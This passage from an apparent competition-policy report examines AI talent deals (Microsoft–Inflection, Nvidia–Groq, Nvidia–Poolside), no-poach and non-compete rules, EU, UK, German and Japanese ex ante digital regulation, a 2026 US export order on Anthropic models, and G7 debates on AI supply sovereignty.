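France's decision concerned engineering and IT consultancies, not AI developers. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *No-poach practices*, Ausy and Alten had a "gentlemen's agreement" from 2007 to 2016 not to hire each other's business managers. For part of 2018, Bertrandt and Expleo had a similar agreement covering their employees, and they reminded each other of it to avoid a "hiring war". Both agreements also covered people who applied on their own initiative.

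The Autorité fined Alten €24 million, Bertrandt €3.6 million and Expleo €1.9 million. Ausy paid nothing because it had reported its agreement with Alten in 2018. The Autorité treated the agreements as anticompetitive by their nature, so it didn't have to prove that they had reduced pay.

The Autorité accepted the non-solicitation clauses that some of the companies had also put in contracts for joint projects, because these were limited in scope and duration and had a legitimate aim. A consultancy that sends an engineer to work with a partner for six months has a good reason to ask the partner not to recruit that engineer. Comte (2025) concluded that the Autorité had penalised the arrangements that had no economic rationale and no limits. By the same reasoning, a cloud company and an AI developer could probably agree not to recruit each other's engineers from a shared project, but not to stop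 hiring from each other altogether.

According to LexBlog, the decision imposed the highest fine ever for a standalone no-poach infringement. Nine days earlier, the European Commission had fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, but that fine also covered market sharing and the exchange of sensitive information. The French decision may not be final, because Bertrandt said it would appeal (Comte, 2025, *French decision against no-poach cartel faces multiple appeals*).

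### Non-compete terms

The United States nearly banned non-compete terms. In April 2024, the FTC adopted a rule against almost all of them and estimated that they bound 30 million workers, about one in five American workers. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule that August, holding that the FTC had no power to make it. In September 2025, the FTC dropped its appeal and said it would challenge individual agreements instead. It began with a pet cremation company that had imposed non-compete terms on nearly all its employees.

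State law therefore decides most disputes. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia have their headquarters, enforces almost no non-compete terms against employees. Florida, by contrast, has allowed non-compete terms of up to four years for highly paid staff since 2025.

Other G7 countries allow non-compete terms with limits. British courts enforce them if they are no wider than the employer reasonably needs. French employers have to pay for the restriction and limit its length and area. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some of its British AI staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. A wait that long is harder on a start-up that needs the person now than on the employee, who is still paid, because AI methods can change a great deal in a year.

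### Microsoft and Inflection

In a hire-and-license deal, a large company offers jobs to much of a start-up's team and pays the start-up for permission to use its technology. The start-up can pass the money to its investors and carry on with whoever remains.

Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection, which developed the chatbot Pi. It hired almost the whole team, including two founders, and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which Inflection could still license to others. Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It then had to lend some of the engineers back for a while, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

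Microsoft told the CMA that this was ordinary recruitment. Each employee had chosen individually whether to accept, the deal didn't depend on how many did, and some went elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued. It also argued that hiring people from other companies is part of a free labour market.

The CMA looked at the substance of the deal instead of its form. It found that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying technology separately, and that this extra value existed because the team had already worked together. The team could continue its plans for consumer products inside Microsoft, and an AI model quickly loses value without people who can develop it. The CMA also held that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could count as a merger even without a licence.

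That last point goes further than the case required, since Microsoft had also acquired the licence. It also leaves open how many people make up a team. But the CMA's main conclusion is persuasive, because a company that needs its former engineers back to keep going has lost much more than a few employees.

German and EU officials agreed that the deal was a merger, but neither could review it:

| Authority | Was it a merger? | Could the authority review it? | Result |
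| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK CMA | Yes | Yes, because of the companies' share of UK chatbot visits | Cleared in September 2024 |
| Germany's Bundeskartellamt | Yes | No, because Pi had too few German users | Closed in November 2024 |
| European Commission | Yes | No, because member states withdrew their referrals | No decision |

The German law applies to deals worth more than €400 million, so it can cover young companies with few sales. Microsoft's payments exceeded that amount, but the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). Until this case, the authority had not thought it could review the hiring of a team, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025).

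Seven EU member states had asked the Commission to examine the deal. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court restricted such referrals in September 2024 (Clifford Chance, *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control*, 2024).

The CMA could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection partly because of OpenAI. It can review a merger if the companies together supply at least a quarter of a product in the UK and the deal increases that share. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. This put the combined share above 25 percent, with Inflection contributing less than 5 percentage points. Without ChatGPT, the share held by Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, would probably have been far too small to meet the threshold.

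The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi was a weak competitor. Few people in the UK used it, and Inflection had struggled to keep users. Competing developers said they could easily copy Pi's main distinguishing feature, a focus on emotional intelligence, if customers came to value it. Microsoft kept the team after a review that took less than six months.

### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia made a much larger deal on 24 December 2025. Groq announced that its founder Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia, which took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology. Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service. Its chips are for inference, which in early 2026 was a more competitive market than training, according to the US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026).

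The press reported a price of $20 billion, while Nvidia's accounts show $17 billion. Nvidia bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products. It valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of the price left after subtracting identifiable assets. Nvidia attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and future development of the technology.

Under US accounting rules, goodwill arises only when a company acquires a business, so the accounts are strong evidence that Nvidia got much more than a licence. They don't settle whether the deal was a merger, because merger law uses its own definition.

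US companies have to notify the government of purchases of shares or assets above about $134 million. The agencies count exclusive patent licences as assets, but not non-exclusive licences or employees. A company can therefore spend $17 billion on hiring another company's staff and licensing its patents non-exclusively without notifying the government, though it would have to report buying a $200 million factory.

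When companies structure a deal to avoid notification, an exception makes the duty to notify depend on the deal's substance, as Warren and Blumenthal pointed out to Nvidia in March 2026. The Justice Department had begun its inquiry soon after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. In January, the FTC's chair had said his agency was examining such deals, according to 许 in *规避反垄断审查？*.

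The department may find no violation. If it finds one, it could seek fines but probably wouldn't make Nvidia reverse the deal, Stanciuc reports. The maximum fine for failing to notify is about $53,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $19 million, roughly 0.1 percent of what Nvidia paid. A fine that small would do little to deter a company that expected a long review.

### Whether Nvidia removed a rival

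Warren and Blumenthal argue that Nvidia acquired Groq "in all but name". Other companies can still license Groq's technology, but the people most able to improve it now work for Nvidia. In March 2026, Nvidia announced an inference processor based on that technology. OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips, but the talks ended after the deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy inference capacity from Nvidia.

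The OpenAI example is weaker than it looks, because in January 2026 OpenAI also signed a contract worth more than $10 billion with Cerebras, another maker of inference chips. Groq was also so small that, according to Nvidia, including Groq's past results in Nvidia's own would have made no material difference. But small rivals can grow, and AI developers had few alternatives to Nvidia.

The price also has two possible explanations. Investors had valued Groq at about $7 billion, according to 许, and Nvidia paid $10 billion more. Groq's engineers may simply be worth more with Nvidia's money and customers behind them. But $10 billion was only about three weeks of Nvidia's gross profit at the time, so even a small chance that Groq would take sales from Nvidia could have justified the premium. Nvidia's internal documents from before the deal would be better evidence of its reasons, and the Justice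 Department can demand them.

Nvidia calls the deal a success for American innovation. An authority should count that as a benefit if Nvidia can deliver Groq's technology to more customers or sooner, but it doesn't settle whether Nvidia should have notified the deal.

### Poolside, August 2026

Nvidia has since agreed to pay $6 billion to license software from Poolside, which develops coding models, and to hire 109 of its staff (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). If the technology were worth nothing, Nvidia would be paying $55 million per person. Nvidia is separately investing $1 billion in Poolside at a $12 billion valuation, according to 杨 in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*.

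Poolside told its investors that the Nvidia deal was not an acquisition of the company or its staff. Its three founders are staying, unlike Groq's, and it plans to pay the $6 billion to existing investors by the end of 2027, according to 信報's *輝達付60億美元取得Poolside AI模型授權 吸納對方員工*. The $12 billion valuation suggests that a real business will remain, but it is weak evidence because Nvidia agreed to it and has a reason to show that Poolside is still independent.

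Poolside also had trouble paying for computing power. *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026) reports that its founders told shareholders they had lost a large cluster of GPUs because they failed to raise $2 billion within six weeks in late 2025. About 100 Poolside engineers will now work on Nvidia's own open-weight models. This supports the view that such deals rescue people from companies that would otherwise decline. It also shows how the cost of computing can push an independent developer towards a cash-rich supplier.

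### When a hiring deal should count as a merger

Comparing the deals suggests three questions. Did the buyer hire most of the people who carried out an activity? Did it pay their employer or the employer's investors? Does the activity continue at the buyer?

| Question | Microsoft and Inflection | Nvidia and Groq | Nvidia and Poolside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the team? | Yes, almost everyone | Yes, according to press reports | Unclear, and the founders stay |
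| Payment to the employer or investors? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activity continues at the buyer? | Yes, consumer AI | Yes, inference chips | Partly, in open-weight models |

On these answers, the deals with Inflection and Groq should count as mergers, and the one with Poolside is a closer call. The payment matters most in telling a merger from ordinary recruitment, because a start-up that accepts billions of dollars to let its team go is selling something. A company that hires ten engineers from a competitor normally pays the competitor nothing, and the competitor would like to keep them.

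Classifying a deal as a merger would only make it subject to review. An authority would still have to show harm to competition to block it, and the CMA found none in Inflection's case.

### Staff who want to leave

Employees have a strong reason to object to such reviews, because in countries where companies must wait for approval, a team might have to spend months at a start-up it wants to leave. MLGTS's *From killer acquisitions to acqui-hires*, a law firm's commentary, raises the question of what employees want. Employees are not property, and an authority that stopped someone from taking a better job would impose much the same restriction as a non-compete clause.

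An authority could avoid most of this by reviewing only deals that combine mass hiring, a licence and a payment, and leaving people free to apply for jobs individually. But if it waited until the team had moved, it would have few good remedies, because it can't order engineers back to their old employer. It could cancel the licence or release the staff from non-compete terms, but neither would rebuild Groq's team. Reviewing the deal beforehand is more effective but harder on the staff, so a short deadline would be important.

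Hiring deals don't always favour employees either. In July 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Most of the staff stayed behind, and many expected to get little or nothing from the deal until Cognition bought the rest of the company a few days later. In an ordinary acquisition, employees are usually paid for any shares they own, whether or not the buyer wants to keep them on.

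A hiring deal can also reduce pay in the long run. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog cites research by Bar-Isaac and colleagues on companies that acquire teams to gain monopsony power, which here means market power over workers. The engineer in the earlier example got a raise because a second employer could make an offer. If the first employer absorbs the second, that offer disappears, as it would under a no-poach agreement. The effect is likely to be small for AI engineers with many possible employers, but larger for specialists in a field such as inference chips.

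### Investors who need a buyer

Investors fund start-ups partly because a large company might pay for them later, so reviewing these deals could reduce the money available to new competitors. The size of the reduction depends on how often authorities block deals and what the start-up is worth without a deal.

Suppose investors put $100 million into a start-up. They have a 10 percent chance of getting $600 million if the company succeeds alone and a 30 percent chance of getting $150 million from a hiring deal. Otherwise they lose everything. On average they get back $105 million, so the investment is just worthwhile. If authorities banned all hiring deals and no other buyer appeared, the average would fall to $60 million and nobody would invest. If authorities blocked one deal in ten, the average would be $100.5 million, still slightly more than the $100 million they put in. If another buyer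 then paid $100 million whenever a deal was blocked, the average would be $103.5 million.

The objection is therefore strong against a ban but weak against a review that blocks few deals. Delay would do some harm, especially to a start-up that is running out of money. The example also leaves out a benefit of review. A start-up is more likely to succeed alone if the dominant company in its market can't hire away the teams of the other start-ups it works with, and investors would gain from that too.

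## How G7 governments would keep inputs open

A G7 government has three main ways to help new developers get the inputs they need. Its competition authority can bring cases one at a time. Its legislators can adopt ex ante rules, which impose duties on designated companies in advance, without proof of an abuse in each case. The government can also spend public money on domestic suppliers. Cases and rules restrain companies that already control an input, while public investment aims to add new suppliers.

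### Case-by-case enforcement

Ordinary competition law applies to every input and every company, and it covers conduct that no legislator foresaw. WhatsApp was already subject to the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) when Meta banned rival assistants from it, but the European Commission used an ordinary antitrust case to stop the ban. The *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission's first assessment of the DMA, confirms that the Commission may rely on competition law for new practices.

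The main objection is that cases take years, and a start-up that can't get chips won't survive the wait. The US search case against Google began in October 2020 and is still on appeal, and the Autorité had not reached a decision three years after the French raid on Nvidia.

Authorities don't always have to wait for a final decision before they act. The Commission ordered Meta to restore access to WhatsApp about eight months after Meta introduced its new terms. But a temporary order works best when the conduct is visible and easy to reverse. If Nvidia delivered late to customers that also bought from AMD, investigators would first have to compare delivery records to prove it, and an order to deliver sooner would take chips away from other customers.

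### Ex ante rules

The DMA is the most developed set of ex ante rules in the G7. In its review, the Commission argued that individual cases would have taken much longer to achieve the same results and cost companies and authorities more, if they had worked at all. It found that more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, had adopted the new ways for users to transfer their data. New messaging services could also exchange messages with WhatsApp. The cost of compliance fell on the seven companies designated by then, not on start-ups.

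The Commission was judging a law that it enforces itself, after only two years, and its examples come from browsers, app stores and messaging. They are decent evidence that ex ante rules can open up a closed consumer service, but they are little help in judging whether such rules would get a developer more computing power.

Critics can object that rules fit only the services legislators had in mind, and that they aren't always faster than cases. The cloud designations support both points. Few of the duties suit the cloud, and Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply, almost 19 months after the Commission opened its investigations. Rules also still have to be enforced. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings under the DMA. Two had ended in fines, one had ended in changes by Apple, and four were still open.

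Most of the delay occurs only once. From June 2027, a customer that can't move its data out of AWS won't have to define a market or show that Amazon's conduct harms competition. The Commission can also update the duties of designated companies without a new law, and its unfinished third cloud investigation could lead to such an update. Adding a new kind of service would require the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

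*What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted it to expand the duties to cover AI and cloud computing better, but the Commission chose to concentrate on enforcing the existing ones. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, cited reports that the Commission was already delaying decisions for fear of American retaliation. Those reports may be right about particular decisions, but the Commission has since designated two of the largest American cloud services, which is good evidence that fear of retaliation has not stopped enforcement altogether.

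### What the laws reach in late 2026

| Law | Chips | Cloud | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: Digital Markets Act | No | Yes, AWS and Azure, with compliance due by June 2027 | Only as part of a designated service, such as Google Search |
| UK: strategic market status | No | Possible, but no cloud company has the status | Only as part of a designated service |
| Germany: section 19a | Google's and Amazon's in principle, but not Nvidia's | Yes, for Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Yes, for designated companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic |
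| Japan: smartphone law | No | No | Only indirectly, through access to phones |
| US: general antitrust law | Yes, case by case | Yes, case by case | Yes, case by case |

The DMA applies to a fixed list of services that includes search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. AI models are not on the list, but an assistant built on a model might count as a virtual assistant. In April 2026 the Commission said it would assess whether to designate some AI services on that basis. The DMA could then cover ChatGPT as a consumer product, but probably not OpenAI's sales of model access to other developers.

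In the UK, the CMA can give strategic market status to companies with substantial and entrenched market power in a particular digital activity. In October 2025 it gave the status to Google for search and to Apple and Google for mobile platforms. It can then set duties tailored to each company, such as Google's duty to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features. The law covers internet services and digital content, so it could apply to cloud computing and AI models but not to the sale of chips. The CMA could perhaps argue that CUDA, as software, is digital content.

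Section 19a of Germany's competition act falls between case-by-case enforcement and a general rule. The Bundeskartellamt first designates a company that is of paramount importance across several markets. It then needs a separate decision to prohibit a particular practice, but the company has to justify the practice. The designation covers the whole company, including its cloud services and AI models. The authority has designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

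Japan's law, fully in force since December 2025, is much narrower. It applies to Apple and Google and covers smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. It doesn't help anyone train a model, but it may help developers of AI assistants, because the two companies must give other developers' apps access to phone functions on equal terms, with exceptions for purposes such as security.

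The United States has no comparable law. Its general antitrust law covers all the inputs, but enforcers must prove a violation each time. A judge can then impose duties much like ex ante rules, as one did with Google's search data.

None of the four ex ante laws currently applies to Nvidia, and extending them wouldn't be simple, because duties on default settings or data transfers have no obvious equivalent in the sale of scarce chips. Legislators could bar a large chip company from basing delivery times on whether customers buy from rivals. An authority would then not have to prove dominance, but it would still need the delivery records.

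Competition authorities in the UK and Germany can impose remedies in almost any market, including chips, without finding that a company broke the law. The UK authority must first carry out a market investigation, and the German authority a sector inquiry. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will also ban most cloud companies, whatever their size, from charging customers to leave.

### Competitive markets with only foreign suppliers

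Governments also want sovereignty over AI inputs, which here means being able to keep using them without another government's permission. A market can be competitive without providing sovereignty. If ten American companies competed to rent computing power to a French hospital, the hospital would get low prices and good service, but the US government could order all ten to stop serving it. A French monopoly would not be subject to such an order, but it might be slow and expensive.

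More competition doesn't solve the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital can use any of three American AI models, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing on a given day. All three would fail together on about one day in 8,000. If there is also a 1 percent chance each day that Washington cuts off all three, a cutoff is 80 times as likely as a joint failure. A fourth American model would barely reduce the hospital's total risk of having no working model, but a non-American model with the same 5 percent failure rate would reduce it from about 1 percent to about 0.05 percent.

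European companies had only 15 percent of Europe's cloud infrastructure market in 2024, according to figures cited by Kirkwood. Kirkwood also describes a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 that affected government services, healthcare, schools and the police. The outage is good evidence of dependence on a few companies, but weak evidence that foreign companies are the problem, since a European cloud company of the same size could also fail. More competition would help with such outages because customers could spread their work over several suppliers.

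### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited an unspecified national security concern, according to Chan. The order covered only non-Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Customers began to get access back the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5*, 2026).

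The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use other models in the meantime, including OpenAI's and Google's. But the US government could have issued the same order to those companies, so competition among them would not have protected customers from a wider ban.

A competition authority could have done almost nothing about the order, for several reasons:

- A government that restricts exports for security reasons is using its public powers, not running a business, so competition law doesn't apply to it.
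- EU case law excuses a company if its government leaves it no choice. Anthropic didn't decide to exclude Europeans.
- The economic argument for foreclosure doesn't fit. Anthropic lost sales and gained no advantage over a rival.
- An authority in Paris or Brussels can't force Washington to withdraw an order, and a fine on Anthropic would only punish it for obeying American law.

Trade law is a more natural route, but it is not promising. World Trade Organization agreements contain exceptions for national security, and the organization's appeals body has no judges, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing.

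Competition policy can still help before a restriction is imposed. Rules that make it easy to switch clouds or models also make it easier to move to a supplier in another country. Open-weight models offer more protection because customers can run their own copies, though those customers would miss later versions.

### Access for trusted partners

G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, while the order was in force. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. President Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks, as Bitter reported in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order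 13 days after the summit, which removed the most urgent reason for the scheme.

Such a scheme could affect competition. If the partners were countries, a French start-up would have the same access as a French bank. If they were companies, large companies with their own security departments would qualify more easily, and a start-up that didn't qualify might lose customers to a competitor with a better model. Competition authorities would therefore have an interest in the terms, even though they wouldn't negotiate them.

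The US government would also have the final say under the scheme, and could drop a partner or narrow what it may do. Members would get better access to American models but no more independence. At Evian, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU's use of the best AI models was in both sides' interest. According to Chan, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". His government plans to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Bitter concluded that G7 members intend to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation.

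### Public investment in domestic suppliers

Of the three approaches, only public investment can create a supplier beyond the reach of a foreign government. It can also add capacity in a shortage, which fines and rules do not. In early June 2026, before the American order, the European Commission announced a technology sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's AI industry. The Commission has proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, as well as large computing centres called gigafactories.

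Cost is the most serious objection. In November, Xinhua reported that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. That would pay for only 0.6 to 0.7 gigawatts at the cost Nvidia's chief executive has given for an AI data centre, while SoftBank alone plans 5 gigawatts in France. If the gigafactories used Nvidia's products, more than half of the €30 billion would go to Nvidia, and Europe would still depend on an American company for the chips in its own data centres.

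Supporters can reply that partial independence is still worth having. Washington could stop future chip deliveries, but would find it much harder to stop chips already running in a European data centre. Independence also depends on who owns the data centres. France's plans rely heavily on foreign investors, as Stanciuc observed, so owners abroad may still control a data centre in France.

Governments can also limit the cost by protecting only the services whose loss would do the most damage. Suppose a public body spends €100 million a year on American cloud services, and a European supplier would charge 20 percent more. If a cut-off would cost the body €500 million and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is €10 million a year. Moving everything would cost an extra €20 million a year, which is more than the expected loss. But if services that make up a tenth of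 the spending account for €400 million of the damage, moving just those would cost an extra €2 million a year and avoid an expected loss of €8 million.

In a joint position published by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), France and the Netherlands asked for a more risk-based supply policy in the sovereignty package, along with measures to create predictable demand for European products. Demand may be as important as subsidies, because a company with a ten-year public contract can borrow money to build a data centre. But guaranteed demand also reduces the pressure on suppliers to improve.

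EU law restricts subsidies too, because they can distort competition between member states. But several states can fund a joint industrial project within the state aid rules through an Important Project of Common European Interest. France and Germany have agreed to work towards one for AI, according to Science|Business.

### Cooperation between European companies

Two days before the competition summit, European political and business leaders met in the same city. The Élysée, the French president's office, published the result as a *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens pledged to work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*:

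- Mistral and ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, will develop computing capacity in Europe.
- BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will create large chip design centres for cars, aircraft and robots.
- BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop AI models for designing and testing vehicles.
- Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on low-emission aircraft.

The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035, a little under 1 percent of the EU's output. This is an upper estimate from a government promoting the projects, so it's weak evidence of what they will achieve.

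Most of these projects raise few competition concerns, because the companies involved don't compete with each other. BMW sells cars and Mistral sells AI models, so working together doesn't reduce competition between them. Nokia and Ericsson, by contrast, are direct rivals in mobile network equipment. EU rules exempt much joint research between rivals if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. A joint project between Nokia and Ericsson would need closer examination, especially if it covered prices or customers as well as research.

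If Mistral helps to build the project's computing capacity with public support, other European developers may have to rent from a competitor, as they do with American cloud companies. A government could make its support conditional on renting some of the capacity to rivals on fair terms. That would reduce the benefit to Mistral but help keep the input open.

Public ownership could also create a conflict of interest for governments. The Commission is setting up a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could buy shares in AI and chip companies. The Commission would then invest in some companies while enforcing competition law against them and their rivals. It could separate the two tasks, but competitors would have reason to watch how it treated the companies it had invested in.

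### Mergers and national champions

Some European leaders also want merger control to allow larger companies. At an informal meeting in February 2026, EU leaders agreed to press ahead with a review of the merger guidelines "to allow champions to emerge in strategic sectors", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). heise online's *Attack on World Market* reports that technology, telecommunications and defence would count as sectors where size is decisive. Chancellor Merz and President Macron support the idea, but the consumer organisation BEUC warns that weaker merger control would harm consumers.

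Size matters for some AI inputs. The French Treasury argues that moderate concentration in technology can lower production costs and support research, although it also says competition makes companies invest and innovate. A chip company with twice as many customers can spread the cost of designing a chip over twice as many units. The argument is weaker for two cloud companies that already fill large data centres, since combining the companies wouldn't necessarily make their data centres cheaper to run.

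A merger that looks harmless in an open market can also do harm once governments prefer domestic suppliers. Suppose ten equally large companies sell cloud services in Europe, and three of them are European. If two of the three merge, the standard concentration index rises by only 200 points, from 1,000 to 1,200. But if public bodies may buy only from European companies, the relevant market has three suppliers. The same merger raises that market's index by about 2,200 points, to more than 5,500, and leaves those buyers with two suppliers. A government that adopts both policies could therefore give domestic companies the kind of market power it set out to escape.

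Competition authorities don't want to settle such conflicts alone. In a speech in Bonn two weeks before the Paris summit, the president of the Autorité said merger control was under pressure "from all sides" to consider aims such as economic sovereignty and resilience (*10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence*, 2026). He warned against expecting authorities to make trade-offs that only elected politicians can make. His position is sensible, because an authority can estimate how much a merger would raise prices but has no special knowledge of how much independence is worth. A government that wants a merger for reasons of sovereignty could approve it openly and explain the harm to competition, as German law already allows the economy minister to do.

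### Disagreements a G7 text would have to bridge

The oldest disagreement is between the members that have adopted ex ante rules and the United States, which relies on general antitrust law. The members could accept both approaches as legitimate, but a company would then have different duties in each country. They would find it easier to agree on facts, such as which obstacles stop customers from switching cloud providers.

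This is harder because most of the companies designated under these laws are American, so Washington can see the rules as a trade barrier. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules that he considered discriminatory. According to Agence Europe, Macron and Merz rejected foreign interference in the EU's digital rules, though Macron conceded that Europe depends on others for cloud technology. The Europeans can reply that the DMA's tests don't include nationality, and that the Commission has also designated the Dutch-based Booking and China's ByteDance. That is a good defence of the law, but it's less convincing for a policy that reserves public contracts for European suppliers.

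A preference for European suppliers would also divide the non-US members. Canada's Cohere, Japan's Sakana AI and the UK's Synthesia are outside the EU. Cohere has bought the German developer Aleph Alpha, and its chief executive wants partnerships with every G7 country. A text that supported "trusted" suppliers instead of domestic ones might suit Canada, Japan and the UK, but the members would have to decide whether American companies qualify.

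The members may also want different exceptions for cooperation between companies. European governments are encouraging industrial projects, while American enforcers are considering how to treat agreements on AI safety. Under a common test, officials could check whether the companies compete with each other, what the agreement stops them from doing, and whether a less restrictive agreement would achieve the same aim. They could apply the test to a chip design centre in Europe or a safety agreement in California.

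Export restrictions would probably be the hardest subject. Other members would like a promise that the United States won't cut them off without warning, but it is unlikely to limit its security powers in a text on competition. The officials who met in Paris couldn't have made that promise, because none of their agencies controls American exports. A more realistic request, for leaders rather than competition authorities, would be advance notice and time for customers to move to another model.
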